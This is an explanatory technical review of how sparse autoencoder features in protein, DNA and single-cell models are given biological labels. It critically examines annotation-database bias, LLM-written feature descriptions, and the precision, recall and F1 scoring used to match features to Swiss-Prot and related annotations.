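# Biological interpretation of sparse autoencoder features: methods, annotation bias and limits

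## Biological models, sparse autoencoders and annotation databases

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one to interpret it. It expresses the larger network's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a learned set of thousands. Each direction in the set is called a feature. The method became established in the study of large language models. Since 2024, researchers have also applied it to models of proteins, DNA and single cells, and have given many of the resulting features biological labels such as "kinase binding site", "start of an exon" and "cell cycle".

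Features of biological models are harder to label than features of language models. A reader can often see what the sentences that activate a language-model feature have in common, but even most biologists cannot do this with amino acid sequences. Labels therefore usually come from a database, a statistical test or a description written by another AI model. How informative a label is depends on what the biological model was trained to do, how the SAE divides the model's activations into features, and who annotated the database.

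### What the models take in and predict

Each model discussed here is trained to predict a withheld part of its input, without biological labels.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are twenty common kinds. Biologists call each amino acid in the chain a residue. ESM-2, a family of protein language models from Meta, takes in the chain as a string of letters, with one position per residue. The models learn to predict randomly masked letters, an objective that *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models* describes as common to many protein language models.

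Evo 2 does something similar for DNA, but in one direction only. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained it on 9.3 trillion base pairs to predict the next base from those before it. Each position is one base. The model's internal state at a base can reflect only that base and those before it, whereas ESM-2's state at a residue can draw on the whole chain. This matters when labelling features, because an Evo 2 feature may become active just after the thing it responds to. For example, Brixi and colleagues describe a feature that is active immediately downstream of frameshift mutations, which change how a gene's bases are grouped into threes.

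Single-cell models take as input the amount of RNA a cell holds from each of its genes, rather than a sequence. Geneformer divides each gene's expression in the cell by that gene's typical (median non-zero) expression across the training data, then ranks the genes by the result (Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*). For example, a housekeeping gene with an expression of 50 in this cell and a typical expression of 50 scores 1. A gene for a transcription factor (a protein that switches other genes on or off) with an expression of 5 and a typical expression of 1 scores 5, so it ranks higher. Training masks 15% of the genes in each cell, and the model predicts them from a vocabulary of 20,271. The newer Geneformer models were trained on about 104 million human cells and accept up to 4,096 genes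 per cell.

scGPT, the other single-cell model that recurs in this literature, keeps the amounts. It receives each gene together with a binned expression value and predicts the values that training has masked. *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models* points out what Geneformer gives up by ranking: absolute abundance, and the information that a gene is not expressed at all.

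In both models, each position represents one gene in one cell. The model's internal state for a gene therefore differs from cell to cell, and a feature can be active on the cell-division gene CDK1 in a dividing cell but inactive on it in a resting one. The order of positions means little, because genes that are adjacent in a ranking need not be adjacent on a chromosome. Researchers therefore label single-cell features by lists of genes, whereas they label protein and DNA features by locations in a sequence.

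### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Each layer of these models represents each position as a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is 320 in the smallest ESM-2 model, 512 in scGPT, 1,152 in the large Geneformer model and 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. Each layer adds its output to the vector and passes the sum to the next layer. This running sum is called the residual stream, and most biological SAEs work on it.

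Most of the $d$ numbers respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition. A model with more concepts to represent than dimensions can give each concept a direction instead of its own axis. A space of several hundred dimensions has only several hundred perpendicular axes, but it has room for far more directions that are almost perpendicular. The slight overlaps between these directions do little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. For example, a residue is seldom part of a kinase active site and a zinc finger at the same time, so the directions for those two concepts can overlap slightly without causing much interference.

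An SAE tries to recover the directions. It takes the vector $\mathbf{x}$ at one position and computes a longer vector $\mathbf{f}$, the sparse code, with one entry per feature:

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_e\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_e)$$

Here $W_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ are the weights and offsets of the encoder, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the entries that remain:

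$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \boldsymbol{\varepsilon} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is the feature's activation, or how strongly it is active at this position. The reconstruction error $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is the part that the sum fails to reproduce. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make $\lVert\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}\rVert^2$ small.

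With more features than dimensions, a small error is easy to reach if all features may be active at once, and the code would then explain nothing. Something has to force most of them to zero. One way is an L1 penalty, which Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, used for ESM-2. It adds the summed size of the activations to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

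A larger $\lambda$ makes the code sparser but the reconstruction worse. TopK needs no penalty because $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so exactly $k$ features are available at every position. BatchTopK instead keeps the $kB$ largest entries across a batch of $B$ positions, so a complicated position can have more features than a simple one. The interpretability company Goodfire trained the Evo 2 SAEs with the Arc Institute and tried both an L1 penalty and BatchTopK. According to Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, BatchTopK reached a lower training loss, and its features looked equally crisp.

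A two-dimensional example shows how TopK selects features. Suppose the SAE has three features with directions $\mathbf{d}_1=(1,\,0)$, $\mathbf{d}_2=(0,\,1)$ and $\mathbf{d}_3=(0.6,\,0.8)$, and the vector at some residue is $\mathbf{x}=(3.1,\,3.9)$. If we ignore the offsets and the encoder takes the dot product of $\mathbf{x}$ with each direction, the three values are 3.1, 3.9 and $0.6\times3.1+0.8\times3.9=4.98$. TopK with $k=1$ keeps only feature 3. The reconstruction is $4.98\times(0.6,\,0.8)\approx(2.99,\,3.98)$, and the squared error is about 0.02.

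Features 1 and 2 together would have reconstructed the vector perfectly, with activations of 3.1 and 3.9. Under an L1 penalty with $\lambda=0.1$, that code has a loss of $0+0.1\times7.0=0.70$, while feature 3 alone has a loss of $0.02+0.1\times4.98\approx0.52$, so training favours feature 3 alone. With $\lambda$ below about 0.01, the two-feature code has the lower loss. If feature 1 marks aspartate, feature 2 marks a certain kind of loop, and feature 3 marks the catalytic aspartate of kinases, then whether a "kinase" feature appears depends on the strength of the SAE's sparsity penalty, even though the biological model's computation is the same in both cases.

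Biology that ends up in the error term $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ gets no feature and therefore no label. In the Geneformer SAEs from *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026), the error term accounts for about 15% to 23% of the variance, depending on the layer.

### The databases behind the labels

An annotation is a database record that a gene, protein, residue or stretch of DNA has some property. For proteins, the main source is Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of the UniProt knowledgebase. Professional curators in the UniProt consortium read the literature and write an entry for each protein. Entries often identify the specific residues that form an active site, a disulfide bond or a zinc finger. Some annotations come from experiments on the protein itself, while curators copy others from well-studied homologs, which are proteins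 that share a common ancestor with it.

Labels for single-cell features come from databases about genes. The Gene Ontology is a controlled vocabulary of molecular functions, biological processes and cell components, together with records that attach its terms to genes. Curators at many member databases write some of these records, and software infers many others from sequence. KEGG and Reactome describe pathways, the chains of reactions and signals in which gene products take part. A research group in Kyoto draws the KEGG maps by hand. Reactome's staff write its pathways with outside biologists, and other specialists review them. For labelling, all three databases serve as collections of named gene sets.

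STRING and TRRUST record relationships between pairs of genes or proteins. STRING scores how likely two proteins are to be functionally associated, using evidence from laboratory experiments, other databases, automatic text mining, conserved gene neighbourhoods and co-expression (the tendency of two genes to be active in the same samples). Associated proteins do not necessarily interact physically. Because the score includes co-expression, it is not wholly independent of a model that learned from expression data. TRRUST lists human and mouse transcription factors with the genes they regulate. Its curators used text mining to find candidate sentences in published abstracts, then checked them by hand.

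These records exist only where someone has done an experiment or noticed a resemblance and someone else has entered it, so coverage is far denser for some genes and species than for others. A missing record is weak evidence that a function is absent, because the function may be untested, published but not yet curated, or recorded in a different database. Kendiukhov notes that TRRUST holds only a fraction of true regulatory relationships. Records of short functional motifs are very scarce. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that curators of the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database had entered only about 350 by 2025, because finding a motif requires locating protein regions with a shared function and then aligning them.

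One of Simon and Zou's features is active on a conserved residue in the Nudix box, a motif in a family of enzymes that cut up nucleotide compounds. Every protein with a high activation had the Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot except one (accession B2GFH1), which the scoring rules counted as a false positive. A second database, InterPro, does list a Nudix motif for that protein. The databases seldom record that someone looked for a function and failed to find it, so a test that needs negative examples generally has to treat a missing annotation as a negative, and will sometimes count a correct match as a false positive.

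### The studies that recur

Simon and Zou trained SAEs on all six layers of the 8-million-parameter ESM-2, expanding 320 dimensions to 10,240 features. (One passage of the preprint has 10,420, which doesn't match the expansion factor of 32.) They used five million protein sequences for training and labeled the features by comparing them with 433 kinds of Swiss-Prot annotation across 50,000 proteins.

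Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) presented InterProt in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*. They also trained SAEs on ESM-2's residual stream, and sorted the features into generic ones and ones specific to a protein family. They then fitted linear models to the features to predict properties such as heat stability and a protein's location in the cell.

Brixi and colleagues trained their main SAE on layer 26 of the 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2. It expands the layer's 4,096 dimensions into 32,768 features, using BatchTopK with $k=64$. They trained it on one billion bases, half from complete bacterial and archaeal genomes and half from gene-rich regions of 16 eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus). Goodfire chose layer 26 because, on a first inspection, it had the most interesting biological features, so this layer is a poor guide to how much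 recognisable biology a typical layer of Evo 2 holds.

Kendiukhov trained TopK SAEs ($k=32$) on every layer of two single-cell models and obtained 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. Kendiukhov then statistically compared each feature's twenty most strongly activated genes with the Gene Ontology, KEGG, Reactome, STRING and TRRUST.

The feature totals in this atlas are not a count of the concepts in the models. Kendiukhov gave each of Geneformer's 18 layers a dictionary of 4,608 features, four times the number of dimensions, for a total of 82,944. Of these, 419 were never active on the test data, leaving 82,525. The scGPT total was reached the same way, from 12 layers of 2,048 features. Kendiukhov interprets the Geneformer total as at least 82,525 biological concepts packed into 1,152 dimensions. But each layer has its own 1,152-dimensional vector, and dictionaries twice as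 large could well have produced a much higher total.

Kendiukhov trained the main Geneformer SAEs on 2,000 cells of K562, an immortalised leukaemia line. Chen and colleagues, who built Geneformer, deliberately excluded malignant cells and immortalised lines from its training data. The atlas therefore shows how Geneformer processes a type of cell it was not trained on, though Kendiukhov also trained SAEs for four layers on a mixture that includes normal human tissue. The scGPT features come from 3,000 cells of normal immune, kidney and lung tissue. The atlas also lists Geneformer as trained by next-token prediction on about 30 million cells, but the masked objective and 104 million cells that Chen and colleagues report are a better guide to this version of the model.

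Newer work is larger in scale. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses an SAE with 16,384 features for layer 60 of ESMC, a protein model with six billion parameters. A team of GPT-5 agents wrote a biological description of every feature. Because every feature now has a label, it is more important to know what a label means.

### Four claims that a label can make

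The statement "Feature 8704 is a kinase active-site feature" can mean at least four things. It can mean that the feature is active where a database has a kinase annotation, that the model learned to recognise kinase active sites in training, or that the model uses this recognition when it makes predictions. A biologist may well take it to mean that the residues perform a kinase's function in a living organism.

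A protein kinase is an enzyme that moves a phosphate group from ATP, the cell's energy carrier, onto another protein. In most kinases, the catalytic loop contains the residues histidine, arginine and aspartate in a row (HRD in the one-letter code), and Swiss-Prot records the aspartate as an active site that acts as a proton acceptor. The summary that the language model Claude wrote for feature 8704 in Simon and Zou's fourth layer mentions these proton acceptors. The example that follows uses a similar but hypothetical feature, which activates on that aspartate in many kinases.

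A feature can match a Swiss-Prot kinase annotation even if the model has learned nothing about kinases, because the match only shows that the two mark similar positions. The amino acid sequence is in the input, and even an untrained network preserves much of the information about which amino acid is where. When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained SAEs on the resulting model, hundreds of features still picked out single amino acids. None of them matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so this particular concern does not undermine Simon and Zou's own labels. But a feature that only marks an aspartate with a histidine two positions before it would look like an excellent kinase detector in a test set where kinases are common and other proteins with that pattern are rare.

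Suppose instead that training did produce the feature. It disappears when the weights are shuffled, it is inactive on HRD in unrelated proteins, and it is active in protein kinase A, where a tyrosine replaces the histidine. The model has learned the pattern, but it may not use this feature. If the model predicts masked residues in kinases just as well after the feature is set to zero, then the later layers either don't use it or get the same information elsewhere. *From conservation scores to language models* makes the same point about attention, the mechanism that passes information between positions in these models: attention patterns that match a protein's three-dimensional contacts do not prove that the model relies on structure to make its predictions.

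If setting the feature to zero makes the model worse at predicting the catalytic loop, the model uses the feature, but the claim that the feature indicates catalytic activity can still be false. Roughly one in ten human kinases is a pseudokinase, a protein that descends from working kinases and keeps their fold and much of their sequence, but lacks one or more of the residues normally needed for catalysis. Some pseudokinases retain the aspartate in the catalytic loop and have lost a different residue. The feature could be active on these proteins and improve the model's predictions for them too, because training rewards accurate prediction of amino acids, and related proteins have similar sequences whether or not they still work as enzymes. Finding out whether a given protein transfers phosphate requires an experiment, and a few supposed pseudokinases have turned out to be active when tested.

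A later claim can also be true when an earlier one is false. A model may depend on a feature that matches no annotation, and a residue may be essential to an enzyme even if nothing in the model represents it. A failed database match is therefore evidence against only the first of the four claims.

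## Naming a feature from the inputs that activate it most

The most direct way to label a feature is to look at the inputs that activate it most and work out what they have in common. For proteins, this usually requires a picture of the folded molecule or the database record for each example. Since 2024, large language models have often reviewed the examples and written the labels.

### From a ranked list to a label

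Researchers first rank sequences by how strongly they activate the feature. To do this, they run the model and its SAE over a large collection of sequences and record the feature's highest activation in each one. Simon and Zou did this with 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins, then divided each feature's activations by the largest value they found, so that the activations range from 0 to 1. The proteins with values closest to 1 are the feature's top-activating examples.

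Next, researchers mark the active residues on each example. A short motif shows up in the sequence as the same few letters in protein after protein. Other patterns appear only on the folded structure, where residues far apart in the chain can touch. To measure both kinds of closeness, Simon and Zou started from a protein's most active residue and averaged the activation within two positions along the chain and, separately, within 6 ångströms in space. They then compared each average with the result for shuffled activations. Viewing the structure helps researchers interpret features such as Simon and Zou's feature 8386, which is active on a coil of short strands called a hexapeptide beta helix. The proteins that contain this coil have varied functions, and Swiss-Prot has no annotation for it.

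The next step is to propose a label. If the top ten examples are all kinases, they share a fold, a catalytic loop, an ATP-binding pocket and an ancestor, and a label based on any of these fits them equally well. Choosing between these labels requires proteins that have one of the properties but lack another, and such proteins may rank far below the top examples. The last step is therefore to test the label on inputs that were not used to propose it.

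For single-cell models, the ranking gives a list of genes, which researchers usually pass to a statistical test rather than a reader.

### Automated descriptions of ESM-2 features

Simon and Zou automated the procedure for 1,200 randomly chosen features. For each one, they picked ten proteins whose highest activation was above 0.9, two from each tenth of the range below that, and ten on which the feature was inactive. A describer needs the weak and inactive examples because the strongest ones alone don't show where the feature stops activating.

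Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a table with each protein's Swiss-Prot record, its highest activation and the residues on which the feature was active. Claude wrote a description of the feature and a one-sentence summary. They then gave Claude the description and the records of a second set of proteins, without activations, and asked it to predict the highest activation in each. The median correlation between predicted and measured activations across features was 0.72. The best of their published examples, a feature for the Nudix box, scored 0.98, and the kinase feature 8704 scored 0.75. They had excluded features that fewer than 20 proteins activated strongly, so the median does not cover features that respond to something rare.

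Claude could have made many of these predictions without knowing what the feature responds to. The records included each protein's name, family, enzyme class and a written summary of its function. Simon and Zou left out all of these when they matched features to annotations by computer. If a feature's description mentions glycosyltransferases, Claude can predict high activation for any protein with "glycosyltransferase" in its name.

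A rough calculation shows that Claude could match the median correlation Simon and Zou report, 0.72, just by recognising protein families. The sampling rule gives a test set of 38 proteins: ten inactive, ten near the maximum and 18 spread evenly between. Suppose Claude recognised the ten near the maximum by their family and predicted 1 for those and 0 for everything else. If we place each protein at the middle of its activation range, the correlation is 0.75. Real families won't line up with activation this neatly, and nothing shows that Claude worked this way, but the reported median doesn't rule it out.

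Simon and Zou also found that the description scores correlated only weakly (0.11) with how well a feature matched a Swiss-Prot annotation. They take this as a sign that Claude can describe features that the annotations miss. It could also mean that family names and function texts gave Claude another way to get the answer.

The score also doesn't measure whether a summary places the activity in the right part of the protein. Claude was also asked for the amino acids at the active positions, but the test covered only one number per protein. Feature 1503, for example, is active in TonB-dependent receptors, which are barrel-shaped proteins that carry nutrients through the outer membrane of bacteria. Claude's summary places the activity on the loops outside the cell that bind the nutrient. If it had named the barrel's strands instead, its predictions could have scored just as well, because the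 same proteins would still rank highest. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) examines whether features of the same small ESM-2 model can be labeled at the level of single residues, including labels for local geometry.

### GPT-5 labels for all 16,384 ESMC features

Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, released ESMC on May 27, 2026, with descriptions covering an entire dictionary of features (Biohub, 2026). Candido, Hayes and colleagues (2026) present the model and its features in the preprint *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*. Biohub's page accompanying the code, *A world model of protein biology*, describes the labelling as an automated pipeline that maps features onto known biology from protein databases.

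According to Yoo's slides on the preprint, several GPT-5 agents look at the Swiss-Prot proteins on which a feature is most active, along with their functional annotations and secondary structure. The agents propose a hypothesis, check it against held-out proteins and try again, using several different splits of the data. This is a better design than a single pass because the agents can drop a hypothesis that fails.

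People who use the labels see little of this checking. Biohub's public table, *ESMC SAE Features*, has thirteen columns, including each feature's description, category and strongest examples, but no score for how well the description predicted the held-out proteins.

The first entry shows why a score would help. According to its summary, feature 0 is active mainly on the Nudix box, given as E(x)7E(x)11EE, where E is glutamate and x is any residue. Biochemists usually write the box as Gx5Ex7REUxEExGU, where U is a bulky water-repelling residue. The last two glutamates come 12 and 13 positions after the first in that pattern, but 20 and 21 positions after it in the summary's version. The feature may well be a good Nudix detector, but a search for new Nudix enzymes using the label's formula would miss most of them.

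The agents also described nearly every feature. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* places 16,113 of the 16,384 features (98%) in eleven categories, such as structural motifs (3,096), ligand-binding sites (2,984) and catalytic function (1,189). In contrast, fewer than 20% of Simon and Zou's features matched a Swiss-Prot concept. ESMC is a far larger model and may have clearer features, but agents writing free text can also nearly always produce a description, even for a feature that would match nothing in a database.

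The same enzyme study shows how easily a label can appear to be confirmed by the annotations used to write it. GPT-5 had described the feature that best separates hydrolases from other enzymes as the catalytic triad typical of one large group of hydrolases. The study treats this agreement with textbook biochemistry as evidence for the labels. However, the agents could see Swiss-Prot's functional annotations when they wrote the description, and the study took its enzyme classes from Swiss-Prot too. A feature that is active mostly on hydrolases would probably get a label about hydrolase chemistry, whichever property of those proteins it responds to.

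### Labels as predictions that can fail

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, turned each label into a prediction and tested it. They studied 141 features from a middle layer of Boltz-1, an open-source model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. They used 196,175 residues from Swiss-Prot and counted a feature as active where it reached at least 60% of its maximum activation.

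The first step, before describing a feature, was to test whether its examples have anything in common. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given five short stretches of protein, four that activated the feature and one intruder, and had to pick out the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Claude was right at least half the time for 17 of the 141 features.

The result depended heavily on the maximum length allowed for Claude's answer. On control features that mark a single amino acid, Claude was right 17% of the time with a limit of 16 tokens and 97% of the time with a limit of 512, so the shorter limit would have made even the simplest features look uninterpretable.

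Passing the test turned out to be weak evidence that a feature reflects biological context. Jedryszek and Crook wrote a simple rule that compares only the highlighted amino acids, and it found the intruder in 36.3% of trials, compared with 34.3% for Claude. Of the 17 features that passed with Claude as judge, 16 also passed with the rule. Jedryszek and Crook recommend choosing intruders with the same highlighted amino acid as the other examples, so that the judge has to use other information.

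In a separate step, Claude described each of the 17 features. Jedryszek and Crook split each description by hand into a claim about the amino acid and a claim about its surroundings, and chose the matching annotation before calculating anything. For example, "Active on zinc-coordinating cysteines" predicts that the feature's active residues are cysteines and that they bind zinc more often than other cysteines do.

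The comparison with other cysteines is essential. Suppose one residue in 1,000 binds zinc, but one cysteine in 20 does. If a feature is active on cysteines at random, 5% of the residues that activate it will bind zinc. That is a 50-fold enrichment over all residues, but no enrichment over other cysteines.

All 17 claims about amino acids held up, as expected, because Claude had seen the highlighted residues. Of the 16 claims about surroundings that the annotations could test, 11 held up. Four features related to zinc, one of which had narrowly failed the intruder test, were active on annotated zinc sites 6 to 13 times as often as expected from the histidines and cysteines in the data. Claude had seen nearby annotations when it wrote the descriptions, so Jedryszek and Crook repeated the analysis without the proteins it had been shown, and no verdict changed. Stricter exclusions left two features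 untestable and pushed a third below the threshold.

Most of the failures involved broad detectors of one amino acid, which were strongly active in some places and weakly active in many others. Seven of the 17 features were of this kind, and only two of the six with a testable claim about surroundings passed. The other ten features were active on at most 18% of the occurrences of their preferred amino acid, and nine of them passed. Claude may have noticed something else that a few strong examples of a broad feature shared and written it into the label. Some of the failed tests may also have had too little data to detect a real effect.

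These numbers are small and come from a single layer and a single judge. Jedryszek and Crook also chose which features to sample after an earlier sample had given a null result. Their method of splitting a label into separately testable claims is more useful than the 11 out of 16 result, because it exposes a label that is right about the amino acid but wrong about the biology. As they point out, the tests don't show whether Boltz-1 uses the features.

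### What the strongest examples leave out

The main danger of naming a feature from its top inputs is that they can suggest different concepts in different datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues described this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* in 2021, before anyone had trained an SAE on a protein model. They studied individual neurons, and combinations of neurons, in the language model BERT. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron often seemed to share a single simple concept within one dataset, but a different concept in another. This happens partly because any dataset contains only a narrow range of the sentences people could write, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing an interpretation on several datasets.

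Biohub's table allows a similar check for ESMC. It lists each feature's strongest examples from Swiss-Prot alongside its top 100 proteins from UniRef90, a far larger collection that includes many proteins no curator has reviewed. If the two lists lead to different labels, the one based on Swiss-Prot probably describes only the part of the feature's behaviour seen in Swiss-Prot proteins.

Even 100 proteins are a tiny sample of those that activate a feature. According to the same table, the rarest feature is active in about 1.4 million UniRef90 proteins, so its top 100 make up less than one in 10,000 of them. The most common feature is active in practically all of the roughly 208 million. These features could behave quite differently at ordinary strength than at their peak. Common features are also easy to overlook because the normalised activations described in Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview*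 multiply each value by $\log(N/f)$, where $N$ is the number of proteins and $f$ is the number in which the feature is active. If a feature is active in every protein, its normalised activation is zero, however strong the original activation.

The proteins that activate a feature most can also be less varied than they look. Swiss-Prot often holds the same enzyme from dozens of related bacteria. If these fill the top twenty places, they share almost all their residues through common descent and are hardly better evidence than a single protein. On the site PREreview, reviewers of Simon and Zou's preprint asked whether the proteins that activate the glycosyltransferase feature 9046 are simply similar in sequence. They also asked whether features for functional sites activate differently on related proteins that have lost the function, as many pseudokinases have.

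Labels that name a protein family are common in this literature. In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) also used Claude to interpret features, and MIT News reported that the features were most likely to encode protein families and certain functions. Some features are specific to one family, as Adams and colleagues found in ESM-2. But a general feature whose strongest examples all happen to come from one family would have the same top twenty examples, and a describer would probably give it the same label.

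A list of active examples also omits inputs that fit the feature's label but do not activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features miss such inputs in language models. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 pieces of text that activated a feature, asked it to write ten more like them, and defined the feature's sensitivity as the fraction of new texts that activated the feature. In a dictionary of one million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B model, they examined 1,347 features with excellent interpretability scores. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

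Human judges rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, and they gave the same rating to only 83% of the real examples, so the quality of the new texts does not explain the failures. About 6% of the features were this insensitive. That figure may understate the problem, because Tian and colleagues had already excluded nearly four fifths of the features they sampled, mostly rare ones and ones that needed more context than a short snippet provides. Adding an automatically written description to GPT-4.1-mini's instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

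One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. If a dictionary has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, the sparsity penalty favours using only the algebra feature on algebra, so the mathematics feature doesn't activate there. Larger dictionaries contain more of these narrow features, and Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. Only some protein features fit this pattern. Simon and Zou found a feature that is almost exclusive to TonB-dependent receptors, yet two broader beta-barrel features also activate on those receptors. But one of their three glycosyltransferase features, number 6262, is almost inactive on the proteins that most strongly activate the other two, so "glycosyltransferase" would be too broad a label for it.

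Tian and colleagues' method is difficult to apply to proteins. Anyone can check that a new sentence written by GPT-4.1-mini is about watermelons, but checking that a newly generated protein binds zinc requires a laboratory experiment. Researchers therefore have to use natural proteins to look for cases where a feature fails to activate, and it is often unclear which of these proteins have the property in question. For example, one of Jedryszek and Crook's features is active on the histidine of the HRD motif in kinases. It activated on only 9 of the 23 HRD triplets in their data, but its sensitivity may be better than this suggests. At the usual frequencies of these amino acids, about 13 such triplets would occur by chance in 196,175 residues, so many of the 14 on which it was inactive may be outside kinases, where it should be inactive.

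## Matching features to annotated residues and bases

Researchers can compare all of a feature's activity with a database of annotations, rather than reading only its strongest examples. They mark the residues or bases that have a given annotation and those on which the feature is active, then measure how much the two sets overlap. This comparison includes weak activations and annotated positions where the feature is inactive. It tests only whether a feature coincides with an annotation, and the score depends heavily on what researchers decide to count.

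### Precision, recall and F1

The comparison treats the feature as a detector. Researchers pick a threshold and call the feature "on" wherever its activation is higher. A position where the feature is on and the annotation is present is a true positive (TP). If the feature is on without the annotation, the position is a false positive (FP), and if the annotation is there but the feature is off, it is a false negative (FN). Three scores follow:

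$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of a feature's active positions that have the annotation. Recall is the share of annotated positions on which the feature is active. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower value. For example, with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1, F1 is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.5.

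An F1 score means little unless we know how common the annotation is. A useless feature that is on at every position has a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, the share of positions that have the annotation, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. That is 0.02 for an annotation that covers 1% of positions, 0.67 for one that covers 50%, and 0.95 for one that covers 90%.

### Counting recall by domain

Many Swiss-Prot annotations cover a whole domain, a part of the protein chain that usually folds as a unit and can be hundreds of residues long. SAE features are often much narrower. Feature 7653 in Simon and Zou's fourth layer is active on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. Their test set had 45 of these domains, and the feature was on at both positions in every one and nowhere else. Its precision is therefore 1.0. But its recall is only 0.011, because two residues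 are about 1% of a domain some 180 residues long, and the ordinary F1 is

$$\frac{2\times1.0\times0.011}{1.0+0.011}\approx0.02$$

By this measure, a feature that picks out tyrosine recombinases without a single error is hardly better than nothing. Simon and Zou therefore kept precision per residue but changed recall to count domains:

$$\text{recall}_{\text{domain}}=\frac{\text{domains with at least one true positive}}{\text{all annotated domains}}$$

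Feature 7653 is active in all 45 domains, so its adjusted recall is 1.0, and so is its adjusted F1.

The adjustment is reasonable because the mismatch comes from the database. Swiss-Prot records where the domain begins and ends but may not separately record the two positions that the feature marks. A model shouldn't score lower for representing a domain by its most informative residues rather than as a block.

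However, a high score shows only that the feature detected the domain, not that it marks the domain's full extent. A feature that is active on one residue of each domain gets the same recall as one that covers all 180. Using feature 7653 to outline the domain in a new protein would identify only two residues.

A feature can also reach high recall by chance when domains are long. About 1% of residues in proteins are tryptophan. If tryptophans were scattered at random, a feature active on every tryptophan would be active somewhere in about 84% of 180-residue domains, whatever their function. Only the feature's low precision would keep it from matching all of these domains.

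Precision now allows broad features more false positives than narrow ones. A feature that covers all 180 residues of 45 domains has 8,100 true positives, so it can also be on at 4,050 unrelated residues and still have a precision of 0.67. A feature that is on at two residues per domain can be on at only 45 unrelated residues for the same precision. For annotations of single residues, such as active sites, the two ways of counting recall give the same result.

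### How many features matched

Simon and Zou counted a match when the adjusted F1 was above 0.5 both on the proteins used to find the match and on held-out ones. In the best layer, the features had 2,548 matches, compared with at most 46 for the individual neurons of ESM-2 (the 320 numbers in its vector). The features matched 143 distinct concepts, the neurons matched 15, and the shuffled-weight control described earlier matched none.

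The paper later appeared in *Nature Methods*. *From conservation scores to language models*, the October 2026 review, gives 2,309 features for this analysis, with the same 46 neurons and 143 concepts. According to Simon and Zou's revised abstract, the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 captures substantially more concepts than the 8-million-parameter model.

It isn't quite clear what the figure of 2,548 refers to. If it is the number of features, it is 25% of a layer's 10,240, yet Simon and Zou also write that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of features. Their methods section describes counting pairs of a feature and a concept, which could explain the gap. Swiss-Prot concepts overlap, so one feature can match both "transit peptide, mitochondrion" and "transit peptide, any", which are separate entries.

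Comparing the 2,548 matching SAE features with the 46 matching neurons exaggerates the SAE's advantage, because the SAE has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. The match rate is 25% for SAE features and 14% for the 320 neurons. The SAE features matched 143 concepts and the neurons matched 15, which is better evidence that the SAE separates things that neurons mix together, although having more features also gives the SAE more chances to match each concept. The scoring probably puts neurons at a disadvantage too. Simon and Zou rescaled each neuron's values to between 0 and 1 and treated only high values as "on", so a neuron that marks kinases with a strongly negative value would not count. Even so, single neurons matched the protein kinase and tyrosine recombinase domains.

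An F1 threshold of 0.5 is also fairly low. A feature with perfect recall passes with a precision of just over one third, so nearly two thirds of the residues where it is active may lie outside the concept. For example, the TonB-dependent receptor feature mentioned earlier matches the barrel domain of these receptors with an F1 of 0.998, but the two broader beta-barrel features also match it, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611. If the feature with 0.611 has perfect recall, its precision is only 0.44. The matching procedure gives all three features the same label, although "beta barrel" would suit the broader two better.

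The concepts that matched features in Simon and Zou's lists are mostly domains (about 95), along with ten short motifs and three kinds of active site. Simon and Zou also tested helices, strands and turns, which are among the most basic properties of a protein, but none appear in the lists. The model may still represent them. Swiss-Prot records helices and strands only for proteins with experimentally determined structures, so a feature that detected helices perfectly would activate on thousands of unannotated ones, and each would count as a false positive.

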